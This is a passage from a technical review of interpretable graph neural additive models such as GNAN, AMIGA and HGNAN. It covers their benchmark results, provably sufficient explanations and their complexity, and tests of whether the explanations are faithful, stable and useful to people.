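| Crippen | 0.18 | 0.88 | 1.20 | 0.46 |
| BA-Reg 1 | 108.4 | 372.1 | 441.2 | 4.2 |
| BA-Reg 2 | 0.17 | 8.87 | 4.91 | 0.01 |

AMIGA beats GNAN on eight of the ten datasets, and GNAN beats G-NAMRFF on six. The PTC scores are weak evidence, since each test set has only 52 molecules and every model scores close to chance.

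AMIGA's two losses to GNAN may come from its lack of a direct term for graph size, which GNAN can represent through its bias. Larger molecules tend to be more polarizable, and size could also matter on PROTEINS if enzymes and other proteins differ in it. An easy test would be to give AMIGA the number of nodes as an extra graph feature.

### Nodes with several labels

*Evaluating Graph Neural Additive Networks for Multi-Label Node Classification* (Vlas, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at TU Delft, tested GNAN on nodes that can have several labels. The DBLP dataset links 28,702 authors by co-authorship and uses four research areas as labels. The PCG dataset links 3,233 proteins by their interactions and has 15 labels for traits associated with the proteins. The thesis measures performance by average precision, which is closely related to AUPRC.

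| Model | DBLP | PCG |
|---|---|---|
| Features only | 0.350 | 0.148 |
| DeepWalk | 0.585 | 0.229 |
| GraphSAGE | 0.868 | 0.185 |
| GCN | 0.893 | 0.210 |
| GNAN | 0.850 | 0.160 |

GNAN came close to the message-passing networks on DBLP, where co-authors usually share a research area. The thesis says it exceeds "GraphSAGE-level methods", but GraphSAGE scored higher. On PCG, where linked proteins seldom share labels, GNAN did little better than the model without a graph. Vlas didn't tune GNAN and took the other scores from a published benchmark with the same splits, so tuning might narrow the gaps.

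The information GNAN lacks on PCG is probably in the pattern of links, which the model receives only as distances. DeepWalk had the best score on PCG, although it learns only from random walks along the links and doesn't use the features. Its result points to a different cause from the one Vlas suggests, which is that PCG requires interactions between features that GNAN can't represent.

### Are the benchmarks too simple?

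Bechler-Speicher and colleagues explain GNAN's good results by saying that some real-world graph problems are simpler than people expected, since even linear graph networks do well on them.

Citation networks fit this explanation. Brockschmidt notes that the best results on Cora, Citeseer and PubMed need only two rounds of message passing. In Reddy and colleagues' experiments on Cora, a NAM that ignored the links classified 51.4% of papers correctly, G-NAMRFF 79.8% and GCN 81.2%. Using the links raised accuracy by about 28 points, and combining them without the additive restriction added only 1.4 more.

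Molecules don't fit as well. When Alon and Yahav let every atom exchange messages with every other atom in every round, the network no longer used the bonds, and its errors on QM9 became 16 times as large.

A tie between a restricted and an unrestricted model can also mean that the unrestricted one is underperforming. On ENZYMES, a task of sorting 600 enzymes into six classes, a baseline that ignores graph structure scored 65.2% and GIN only 59.6%, which suggested that structure didn't matter. With Alon and Yahav's fix, GIN rose to 67.7%, though its lead over the baseline is well within the spread between runs.

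The BA-Reg tasks avoid this ambiguity because they use artificial graphs with planted houses and were designed to require structure. On BA-Reg 1 (summing the features inside the house), GNAN's error of 372 was not much better than the 450 of a model that ignores structure. On BA-Reg 2 (counting the houses), G-NAMRFF's error was close to that of the structure-free model (4.91 against 5.15), and GNAN's error varied so much between runs that some must have gone badly wrong. GIN nearly solved this task. AMIGA had an advantage on both tasks because the house is one of the 29 patterns it searches for. These results show that the additive restriction can greatly increase error, but real tasks may not resemble these.

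Crippen is closer to real chemistry. Its target is a standard estimate of how readily a molecule dissolves in fat rather than water, which chemists calculate by adding up one number per atom. Each atom's number depends on its neighbours as well as its own element, but GNAN's feature terms don't take the neighbours into account. GNAN's error was 0.88, hardly better than the 0.94 of a model given only atom types, while AMIGA's was 0.46 and GIN's 0.18. Because the target is itself a sum over atoms, a model loses no accuracy on this task by summing over atoms, so GNAN's large error must come from how it computes each atom's term.

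## Computing explanations with guarantees

An additive model's plots show how much each feature added to a score, but not which features were enough to determine the prediction. For instance, a doctor might want to know whether the model would still classify a patient as high-risk if some measurements were slightly off.

A set of features is a sufficient explanation if fixing them at their actual values keeps the prediction the same however the other features vary within a stated range. The set of all features always qualifies, so small sets are more informative. A smallest sufficient explanation has as few features as possible.

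### Four features and their largest drops

Suppose a hypothetical model calls patients high-risk if their score is zero or more. One patient has a score of 1.0, which is the sum of an intercept of −1.0 and four terms:

| Feature | Term | Lowest value in the allowed range | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | +0.7 | −0.8 | 1.5 |
| Blood pressure | −0.3 | −1.2 | 0.9 |
| Heart rate | +0.4 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
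| Age | +1.2 | +0.9 | 0.3 |

If the features can vary independently, the worst case for any group of free features is the sum of their drops. A set is therefore sufficient exactly when the drops of the features outside it add up to no more than the score. Holding temperature fixed leaves possible drops of 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.7, which could overturn the prediction. Holding blood pressure fixed as well leaves 0.8, so the score can't fall below 0.2, and these two features are sufficient. No single feature is sufficient, because temperature has the largest drop and holding it alone isn't enough.

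The general method is to rank the features by how far their terms can fall, then fix their values in that order, starting with the largest drop, until the remaining features can't overturn the prediction. This differs from ranking them by contribution. Age has the largest term but doesn't need to be fixed because that term can't fall far, while blood pressure does, even though its term already counts against the prediction.

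"The same prediction" here means only the same class. The probability could still fall from 73.1% to 55.0%.

Earlier methods started with all the features and greedily tried to free them one at a time. The result has no superfluous feature, but it may not be the smallest set. In the example, a search that freed blood pressure first could free nothing else and would end with three features instead of two.

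### Bounding each network

A plot can miss the lowest value of a neural network's term because the curve may dip between the plotted points. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2026) uses a verifier, a program that proves whether a statement about a network holds for every input in a range.

The program searches for each minimum by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. Suppose the temperature term's minimum lies between −1.3 and 0.7. The verifier checks whether the term is at least −0.3 everywhere in the temperature range. If it isn't, the minimum is below −0.3 and the drop is more than 1.0. If the drop for blood pressure is then shown to be less than 1.0, the program can rank temperature higher without computing either drop exactly. About three queries per feature were often enough to rank all the features.

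The second stage checks sets of top-ranked features on the whole model. If the top five are sufficient, so are the top six, so the program can search for the turning point by halving. With 30 features this takes about five queries, whereas the greedy method takes 30 and trying every subset could take a billion. An ordinary network allows no such shortcut, because the effect of freeing one feature depends on which others are free. (The paper's pseudocode for this stage takes features from the wrong end of the ranking, so a programmer should follow the proofs.)

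The query count that Bassan and colleagues describe, logarithmic in the number of features, applies only to the second stage. The first stage needs several queries for every feature, although they involve only small networks and can run in parallel. Near-ties take longer to rank. In a test with two almost identical networks, sorting time rose from 0.08 to 36.57 seconds as the difference between them shrank from 1 to one ten-millionth.

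For networks this small, a verifier may not be necessary. The graph of a ReLU network with one input is a chain of straight pieces, so its lowest point is at the end of one of them. A network with hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units has at most 65 × 65 × 33, or about 139,000, pieces. A program could trace them all and find the exact minimum. Bassan and colleagues say that exact minima are usually infeasible to compute, which is fair for very deep networks but not for the ones they tested.

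### Sizes and run times

They compared their algorithm with two greedy searches, one that tried features in a fixed order and one that ordered them by how sensitive the prediction was to them. The figures are averages over 50 cases, with a time limit of 600 seconds:

| Dataset | New algorithm | Greedy, fixed order | Greedy, by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (30 features) | 4.0 features, 36 s | 16.6 features, 635 s | 16.3 features, 637 s |
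| Credit (20) | 3.8 features, 133 s | 12.4 features, 474 s | 3.8 features, 408 s |
| Home-equity loans (23) | 5.6 features, 318 s | 15.6 features, 146 s | 9.5 features, 250 s |

The theory guarantees that the new explanations are never larger, but not that they are faster to compute. On the home-equity data, the new algorithm was the slowest of the three. On the breast cancer data, the greedy searches took longer than the time limit on average. Many of them probably stopped early, in which case their explanations would have shrunk further with more time.

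Explanation size also depends on how much the free features are allowed to change. On the home-equity data, reducing the maximum change from 0.5 to 0.1 (in normalised units) halved the average explanation from 5.6 features to 2.8. The breast cancer results in the table are for a maximum change of only 0.01.

Bassan and colleagues also tried replacing each verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced sample points. This took only five to seven seconds per case and gave smaller explanations, but the verifier confirmed just 31% of them as sufficient on the credit data and 25% on the home-equity data. Part of the problem may be that 1,000 points can't cover the combinations of 15 or 20 free features. Sampling each curve separately and adding up the lowest values would probably miss fewer counterexamples, but it wouldn't prove that an explanation is sufficient.

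### Which explanation problems are hard

Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, ask which explanations a program can compute efficiently for any additive model, including the worst cases. Their answers use five complexity classes:

- P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some power of the input's size.
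- NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a program can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time.
- coNP is the same for proofs of "no".
- #P contains the problems of counting how many solutions an NP problem has.
- $\Sigma_2^P$ contains the problems that ask whether some choice works against every possible response.

A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method solves all cases of a problem that is hard for any of the last four classes.

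| Problem | Short list of values per feature, any terms | Numeric range, spline terms | Numeric range, networks or boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a smallest sufficient explanation | P | P | coNP-hard |
| Find the fewest features whose change could flip the class | P | P | NP-complete |
| Decide whether a feature is redundant, meaning that it never affects the class | coNP-complete | P if continuous, coNP-complete if discrete | coNP-complete |
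| Find the share of completions that keep the class | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |
| Shapley values, classification | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |
| Shapley values, regression | P | P | #P-complete |

The first two problems can be solved by finding each term's highest and lowest values. If a term's input has only a few possible values, a program can try them all. For a cubic spline, the program only needs to check the points where the pieces join and where the slope is zero. A deep network can have far too many pieces to check.

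The entry for boosted trees is puzzling. A tree that splits one feature at thresholds is a step function, and a sum of such trees is also a step function, with at most one more step than there are thresholds. A program can therefore check every step. Either the proof uses a different kind of split or the entry is wrong. The entry for networks also needs a qualification because it can't apply to networks with a fixed number of layers, whose pieces a program can trace as described above.

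The third problem is unusual because continuous inputs make it easier. A feature matters if the other features can bring the score close enough to the threshold for that feature to decide the prediction. With discrete values, checking this is like asking whether some of the weights add up to nearly a given total, which is a classic hard problem. With continuous inputs, the other features can produce every score between their lowest and highest totals. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz state that a feature is then redundant only if its term is zero everywhere. This overlooks constant terms and models whose score never crosses the threshold, but a program can also recognise those cases from the highest and lowest values.

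Whether the task is regression or classification matters only for Shapley values. In regression, a feature's Shapley value is its term minus the term's average, so computing it requires only that average. A classifier's output jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, so its Shapley values depend on how many combinations of the other features fall on each side. An analyst can avoid this counting problem by explaining the classifier's score instead of its class.

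Rounding also helps when each feature has few possible values. With 20 features of five values each, there are about 95 trillion combinations. But if every term is rounded to two decimals and all running totals stay between −10 and 10, only 2,001 totals are possible. A program can add one feature at a time and count the combinations that reach each total, which takes about 200,000 steps. The answer is exact for the rounded model, whose scores may differ from the original's by up to 0.1.

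For ordinary neural networks, finding a smallest sufficient explanation is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete, because a program must both choose a set and check it against every possible change. In an additive model, the program can use the ranking to choose the set. Checking the set is as hard in theory for additive networks as for ordinary ones, but much easier in practice when each component network is small and has a single input.

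### Terms that share features

Ranking no longer works once terms share features. In an example from Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, two pairwise terms both depend on a feature $x_2$, and the other features stay fixed:

| | First term | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2=0$ | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| $x_2=1$ | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The score is 1 either way, so the prediction cannot change. But each term can fall to −2, and adding these separate worst cases gives −4, which wrongly suggests that the prediction could change.

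Refaeli and colleagues prove that finding a smallest sufficient explanation is $\Sigma_2^P$-hard if terms can combine up to some fixed number of features. The theorem doesn't establish that two features are enough for this hardness, so purely pairwise models might be easier.

They offer two ways around the problem. One is to add up the separate worst cases anyway, which always gives a sufficient set, though it may be larger than necessary. The other is to merge features into blocks when they interact, either directly or through a chain of other features. Since the blocks share no features, their worst cases do add up, and the result is an explanation of the smallest possible size. This works only if the blocks are small. The block method gave smaller explanations than both greedy searches on all nine datasets, and the first method did so on four. But when terms could combine four features,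 the block method finished within an hour on only 32% of the cases in a bike-rental dataset.

For one heart patient, the first method found a sufficient set of five features. Refaeli and colleagues write that no explanation with four or fewer exists, but their proof covers only sets that survive the separate worst cases. A smaller set could still be sufficient in the ordinary sense. This does happen: on a diabetes dataset, exhaustive search found explanations with 0.62 features on average, compared with 0.82 for the first method. (The averages are below one because many predictions can't change at all within the small range allowed.)

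### Ranking the nodes of a graph

These algorithms are for tables, but GNAN's equation implies that the ranking also works on a graph whose edges stay fixed. GNAN's score is the sum, over all nodes, of each node's feature term times its structural weight, so the largest drop in the score that changing one node's features can cause doesn't depend on the other nodes' features.

In the earlier path A–B–C, the score was 1.45, the feature terms were 2, 0 and −1, and the structural weights were 1.45, 2 and 1.45. If every feature term can vary between −1 and 2, the score can drop by at most 4.35 through A, 2 through B and 0 through C. If only A is held fixed, the score can fall to −0.55. The smallest sufficient explanation is therefore A and B, even though B's source contribution is zero.

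The same ranking works for AMIGA, whose node terms don't depend on the neighbours' features, but not for G-NAMRFF, which mixes neighbouring values before applying its curves. The ranking doesn't cover adding or removing an edge in any of these models, because that would change the structural weights or their equivalents.

### What a guarantee covers

Such a guarantee applies to one trained model over a stated range of inputs, and widening that range can change the explanation a lot. On a heart disease dataset, Refaeli and colleagues found that their explanations grew from 29% to 61% of the features when each continuous feature could take any value between its minimum and maximum in the training data, instead of moving by at most 0.1.

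The guarantee also doesn't extend to the process that generated the data. If a smallest sufficient explanation for "low risk" in the pneumonia model included asthma, it would prove something about the model's predictions for that patient, but it wouldn't be evidence that asthma protects anyone.

Because the features vary independently, the range can include cases that never occur, such as different readings from the two thermometers that always agree. Suppose their readings are a model's only features, a patient's score is 0.3, and each reading may change by up to two degrees. With slopes of 0.1 and 0, the score can fall by at most 0.2, so the prediction stays the same even if neither reading is fixed. With slopes of 0.5 and −0.4, changes in the two readings can lower the score by 1.0 and 0.8, so both must be fixed. Each explanation is provably correct for its own model, but the two models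 make the same prediction for every real patient, so the data can't show which explanation to report.

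## Tests of whether the explanations are reliable

A sufficient explanation comes with a proof, but the proof concerns only one trained model. People who call an explanation reliable often want more than that, and they can mean at least four different things:

- It is faithful, meaning that it agrees with what the model computes.
- It is plausible, meaning that it agrees with the pattern known to have generated the labels.
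- It is stable, meaning that training the model again gives much the same explanation.
- It is useful, meaning that people understand the model better with it than without it.

An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a faithful explanation of a badly trained model should look implausible, because the model hasn't learned the pattern.

### What "faithful by construction" settles

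Bechler-Speicher and colleagues call SuperMAN's importance scores faithful by construction because the scores add up to the prediction. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues make the same argument for AMIGA.

Requiring node contributions to add up to the score is a weak test, because giving the whole score to the first node in the file would also pass it. GNAN's source and receiver contributions both pass, but only the source contributions predict how far the score falls when a node's feature term is set to zero. A claim that node contributions are faithful is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what change in the input they are supposed to predict.

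### Recovering known effects

On artificial data, researchers can check a model's terms against the true ones. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues generated 2,000 random graphs with 12 nodes each and gave every graph the target

$$\sum_v \Big[3\sin(x_{v1}) + 3\big(1-e^{-p_v/5}\big) + 3\tanh(x_{v2})\big(1-e^{-t_v/2}\big)\Big]$$

plus some noise. Here $x_{v1}$ and $x_{v2}$ are the features of node $v$, and $p_v$ and $t_v$ are the numbers of three-node paths and triangles that contain it. AMIGA saw only the total for each graph and had to work out what each node contributed.

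The model estimated each node's contribution accurately, with typical errors (RMSE) of 0.088 for the feature channel, 0.037 for the structure channel and 0.065 for the interaction channel. The true feature term has a standard deviation of about 2.3, so the feature channel's error is roughly 4% of that. The model's mean absolute error for whole graphs was 1.02, and noise alone accounts for about 0.98 of that.

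The task suited AMIGA, however. The target had the same form as the model, the researchers supplied the two relevant motifs, and the features were independent of the graph's structure, which isn't true of real molecules. The experiment shows that training can find the right terms when the model's form matches the target and the data cover the combinations of features and structure, but it doesn't test other cases.

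Feng, Zheng and colleagues ran a similar experiment with HGNAN on an artificial hypergraph. The true curves for the two features were $-x$ and $\sin(\pi x)$, and the influence of a hyperedge at distance $d$ was $e^{-d/2}$. The learned curves matched the true ones with an $R^2$ of about 0.99, but only after the researchers rescaled and shifted each curve to fit.

Rescaling is fair because the model does not fix the scale, but shifting the distance curve is unfair because it can change whether remote hyperedges have any influence. For example, if a weight falls from 1.0 to 0.5 with distance, shifting it down by 0.5 leaves remote hyperedges with no influence. The experiment therefore confirms the shape of the distance curve but not where it reaches zero.

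### Finding the planted houses

Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues also measured plausibility on the two BA-Reg tasks, where the correct explanation is the set of nodes in the planted houses. They ranked each graph's nodes by the absolute value of their scores and computed the AUROC, which is the probability that a node in a house ranks above a node outside one. Guessing gives 0.5.

Besides the additive models, the tests covered two post-hoc methods for explaining GIN, Integrated Gradients and GNNExplainer. GNNExplainer searches for a small set of nodes that is enough to preserve the network's prediction.

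| Explanation | BA-Reg 1 (sum of features in the house) | BA-Reg 2 (number of houses) |
|---|---|---|
| AMIGA | 0.99 ± 0.02 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| GNAN | 0.71 ± 0.12 | 0.45 ± 0.16 |
| G-NAMRFF | 0.50 ± 0.11 | 0.54 ± 0.08 |
| GIN with GNNExplainer | 0.94 ± 0.11 | 0.72 ± 0.19 |
| GIN with Integrated Gradients | 0.88 ± 0.11 | 0.22 ± 0.11 |

The low scores of GNAN and G-NAMRFF are weak evidence that their explanations are unfaithful, because both models predicted badly on these tasks. On the second task, G-NAMRFF had not learned to find houses at all, so accurate explanations of its calculation should score close to 0.5, and its explanations did.

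The results for GIN are more informative about the explanation methods, because GIN predicted the number of houses almost perfectly and so must have used the houses. But GNNExplainer scored only 0.72, and Integrated Gradients ranked the house nodes below the others. Integrated Gradients attributes predictions only to node features, while the number of houses depends only on the edges.

The comparison probably used GNAN's receiver contributions, since Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues give the formula for these as GNAN's relevance, but their appendix doesn't confirm it. Using receiver contributions may have hurt GNAN's results on the first task by spreading credit to neighbouring nodes. Source contributions would be easy to test too, although they are unlikely to pick out houses the model can't detect.

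AMIGA's near-perfect scores should also be given less weight, because the house is already in its vocabulary of motifs. The model's input therefore includes the number of houses each node belongs to, and the model only has to learn that this number matters. On the first task, the gap between GNNExplainer and AMIGA was also within GNNExplainer's own run-to-run variation. A harder test would plant a pattern outside the vocabulary, such as a ring of six nodes or a bond between two particular types of atom.

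None of the eight other datasets in the comparison has known correct explanations, so nobody can compute these scores for them.

### Removing the important parts

When the true pattern is unknown, researchers often remove the parts that an explanation marks as important and measure how much the prediction worsens. Feng, Zheng and colleagues used two such measures for HGNAN. Comprehensiveness is the loss from removing the top 20% of features and should be high. Sufficiency is the loss from keeping only those features and should be low. A low sufficiency value proves nothing about any single prediction, whereas a sufficient explanation in the formal sense does. For comparison, they ranked the features by gradient × input, which multiplies each feature's value by the local slope of the model.

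HGNAN's explanations did well on NTU2012, a dataset of 3D shapes. Removing the features it ranked highest lowered the probability of the predicted class by 50 percentage points on average, compared with 36 for gradient × input and 7 for random features. Keeping only the top features lowered it by 23 points, compared with 39 for gradient × input and 77 for random features.

The evidence on neighbours is limited because removing one had little effect on performance. Removing the neighbour with the highest weight reduced performance by only about half a percentage point, although this was 12.2 times the loss from removing a random one. On Pokec, a social network, the loss was 0.14 points and the ratio was 1.8.

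The results were also mixed for the metabolic networks, where HGNAN separates real reactions from altered ones. Here the loss is the drop in AUROC, in percentage points, and "context" means the contributions from all reactions other than the candidate.

| Network | Top 20% of features, HGNAN | Top 20%, gradient × input | Random 20% | All context | Ten largest context terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
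| iAF1260b | 30.4 | 25.3 | 3.0 | 7.17 | 4.70 |
| iJR904 | 29.5 | 36.4 | 2.4 | 2.92 | 0.51 |
| iSB619 | 16.9 | 5.4 | 1.0 | 6.26 | 5.04 |
| iYO844 | 26.8 | 35.5 | 1.7 | 3.38 | 0.59 |

On two of the four networks, gradient × input found features whose removal did more damage than those found by HGNAN's own contributions. This can happen even if the contributions are exact, because the test removes a feature by setting it to zero, which changes its term from $f(x)$ to $f(0)$. For example, removing a feature whose term goes from 1.2 to 1.1 matters less than removing one whose term goes from 0.5 to −0.3, even though the first feature contributes more. Gradient × input approximates this change, so it may suit the test better.

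The choice of replacement value causes another problem on Zoo, a dataset of animals in which nearly every feature is a yes-or-no trait. For node predictions, Feng, Zheng and colleagues replaced removed features with their averages. An animal might then have 0.2 for "feathers", a value at which the training data never constrained the curve.

The ten largest context terms account for 66% and 81% of the effect of context on iAF1260b and iSB619, the two networks that Feng, Zheng and colleagues emphasise, but only about 17% on the other two (last column of the table). On iYO844, removing the single largest term even raised the AUROC slightly.

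That isn't evidence of unfaithfulness, because each context term is an exact part of the score, and removing it changes the score by that amount. AUROC also depends on the labels, and a large term can push a prediction in the wrong direction. The experiment instead measures how far the model's useful information is concentrated in a few reactions.

### The noise test on blood markers

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues tested SuperMAN's Crohn's disease models by changing the values of one group of blood or stool tests at a time. They found the direction in which the group's features vary most (the first principal component), shifted the features along it by increasing amounts, and plotted the change in the model's output. Calprotectin, platelets and lymphocytes had the strongest effects in a model that treated each marker separately, while the inflammation group had the strongest effect in the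 best-performing grouped model.

They describe this as a quantitative measure of faithfulness and argue that the effects of the noise align exactly with feature importance. Neither claim follows, because a contribution is the size of a term, while the noise test measures how much the term changes, and a large term can stay constant as its input varies. They also give no figure for the agreement between the two and don't compare the results with another way of ranking the groups. The curves are better understood as a sensitivity analysis, which is still useful.

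In this test, higher calprotectin and platelets appear to raise the risk, and higher lymphocytes appear to lower it. These signs also need checking, because the direction of a principal component is arbitrary. Anyone reading the curves has to verify that "more noise" means higher test results for each marker.

### Agreement with medical knowledge

Most of these papers also point out that their explanations agree with established knowledge. The markers with high importance in SuperMAN are known to be involved in Crohn's disease. In the intensive-care data, its importance scores are high for measures of kidney function, liver injury and strain on the heart. HGNAN gives "milk" a large positive term for mammals.

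Agreement of this kind is a reasonable check for gross errors, such as a model of mammals relying on feathers. It is otherwise weak evidence, because the researchers chose the 17 tests in the Crohn's data to reflect key physiological processes, so almost any three of them would have had a medical explanation. The importance plots for single measurements cover only two randomly chosen patients, one from each dataset, so they don't show how often the model highlights something that makes no sense.

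Agreement can also hide mistakes. GNAN's picture highlighting a mutagenic NO₂ group would have looked equally convincing if GNAN had counted the group as evidence against mutagenicity.

The asthma term in the pneumonia model contradicted medical knowledge, yet it correctly described both the model and the data. A test that scored explanations by their agreement with medical knowledge would have failed this one, although it was the most valuable finding from the model.

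Transfer to new data is better evidence that a model has learned something general. Feng, Zheng and colleagues trained HGNAN on one organism's metabolic network and tested it, unchanged, on another's. It beat the other methods on 8 of 12 pairs of networks. A model trained on iAF1260b had an AUROC of 0.899 on iJR904, nearly as high as the 0.908 of a model trained on iJR904 itself. The curves may still reflect the false examples more than the chemistry, because the researchers made the false examples in the same way for every network.

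### Training the model again

The usual way to measure stability is the bootstrap, which draws new training sets from the original data with replacement and fits the model to each. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues fit GNAN to 200 such training sets drawn from Mutagenicity and plotted the middle 95% of the resulting distance functions.

The scale of that function is arbitrary, so intervals would be more informative for quantities that rescaling doesn't affect. One example is the difference between two atom types' values, multiplied by the weight at a given distance.

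A bootstrap measures only the variation that comes from resampling the data. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared many algorithms for fitting additive models and found that equally accurate ones can produce different or even contradictory models. Concurvity is one reason, and the algorithms' built-in biases are another. According to Zhang and colleagues, the same study found that methods that fit very smooth curves miss real jumps in the data. Such a method would smooth away the same jump in all 200 resamples and produce a narrow interval around the wrong curve.

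Chang and colleagues also found that models which use only a few features can miss patterns and be unfair to rare groups, probably because a rare condition adds little to overall accuracy, even when it is dangerous. They judged additive models built from decision trees to be the most trustworthy overall, which is a reason to fit one alongside a neural model and look at where the curves differ.

A model's explanation may vary between runs even when its prediction is stable. In Feng, Zheng and colleagues' example from NTU2012, HGNAN classified one shape correctly in all ten runs, but the number of neighbours with a nonzero weight varied from 5 to 13. CALM's explanations were steadier. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* reports that, for 77% of features, the decision whether to split the feature's curve was the same in all five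 refits. When a rule appeared in at least three of the five, its threshold typically moved by only 0.08 standard deviations of the feature.

### Networks that select a subgraph

Researchers describe other graph networks besides additive models as interpretable by design. In one common type, a detector picks out a small part of the graph and a classifier makes the prediction from that part, which serves as the explanation.

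When a detector selects part of a graph for a classifier to use, that part can be an unfaithful explanation of the prediction, because the detector has access to the whole graph and nothing explains its choice. For example, the detector could recognise mutagenic molecules by some complicated pattern, then select a carbon atom if the molecule is mutagenic and a hydrogen atom if it isn't. The classifier could then predict perfectly from the selected atom, but the atom shown to the user as an explanation would have nothing to do with the reason for the prediction.

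Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues tested several self-explaining graph networks in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023) and found limitations in both the models and the measures of faithfulness. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues cite that study and a 2026 paper by Azzolin and colleagues when they say that such explanations can be unfaithful.

GNAN and AMIGA avoid this problem because they have no hidden detector. GNAN's weights come from distances, and AMIGA's motif counts come from a fixed procedure. It is less clear that the node version of HGNAN avoids it, because an attention network chooses the neighbours. In the NTU2012 example, all seven neighbours it chose belonged to the target's own class, although only 15 of the 52 candidates did. Feng, Zheng and colleagues present this as a sign that the model ignores misleading neighbours. It could also mean that the attention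 network had already recognised the class, in which case the plots leave out the decisive step.

### Studies with human readers

There is much less evidence on whether people can use these explanations. One of the few tests is the bike-rental study of CALM, in which participants scored 54% with CALM's curves and 34% with a GA2M's plots.

The difference was largest for a question about how long the hour takes to lower the prediction, which 40% answered correctly with CALM and 12% with the GA2M. The 13 participants who called themselves advanced or expert in machine learning scored 65% with CALM and 31% with the GA2M. If everyone answered the same number of questions, the other 12 scored about 42% and 38%, so nearly all of CALM's advantage came from those 13. This is a concern for a method meant to make models easier to understand.

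Besides showing the two models in a fixed order, the study didn't balance the datasets between them or include an ordinary additive model with one curve per feature. It also tested whether people could read a plot, which is easier than noticing that a model is wrong. Even so, participants answered almost half the questions wrong with the better of the two displays, so being able to plot every term of a model doesn't mean that people will read the plots correctly.

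Whether people understand explanations from graph models is still an open question. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues write that humans can fully understand GNAN, and Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues limited the number of curves in AMIGA because people can keep only a few items in mind. Neither group tested readers' understanding. A good test question would be what GNAN's bias means, because it is easy to mistake for an ordinary intercept.

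### Why contributions are not causal effects

An explanation could pass all these tests and still not show what would happen if someone intervened. For example, calprotectin in the stool can help predict Crohn's disease because it is a sign of inflammation, but removing it from the sample would not protect the patient.

The seven-feature data of Zhang and colleagues allow an exact calculation. The outcome there is $2X_1^2 + X_5^3 + 2\sin(X_6)$ plus noise. The feature $X_3$ doesn't appear in this formula, but it influences both $X_5$ and $X_6$:

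$$X_5 = X_3^2, \qquad X_4 = X_2^3 + X_3^2, \qquad X_6 = X_2^2 + X_4^2$$

(each with a little noise). Suppose these equations describe real causes and $X_2$ is 0.5. If someone raises $X_3$ from 0.5 to 1, $X_5^3$ rises by 0.98 and $2\sin(X_6)$ by 1.24, so the outcome rises by about 2.22.

A perfect additive model of the three features in the formula has no term for $X_3$, so its plots suggest that $X_3$ has no effect. The nearly as accurate model that uses $X_3$ in place of $X_5$ has a curve for $X_3$ that rises by about 0.98. Both models' plots describe the models correctly, but no single curve shows the causal effect of changing $X_3$. Either model would predict the full increase if someone measured all its features again after the change.

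Adding more features doesn't necessarily make the explanations more reliable. Including a common cause of a feature and the outcome can remove bias, but including a step on the path from the feature to the outcome removes part of the effect. The predictions don't show which case applies, so an analyst needs outside knowledge of how the data arose.

Graphs add a further difficulty because removing an atom also changes the structure, so the atom's contribution doesn't even predict how the model's score would change. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues suggest using AMIGA's contributions to form hypotheses and then testing them with controlled changes to the graphs, under explicit causal assumptions. For the molecule with three bromine atoms, changing the graph would test only the model. To find out whether bromine causes the mutations, a chemist would have to make the molecule without bromine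 and test it in the laboratory.
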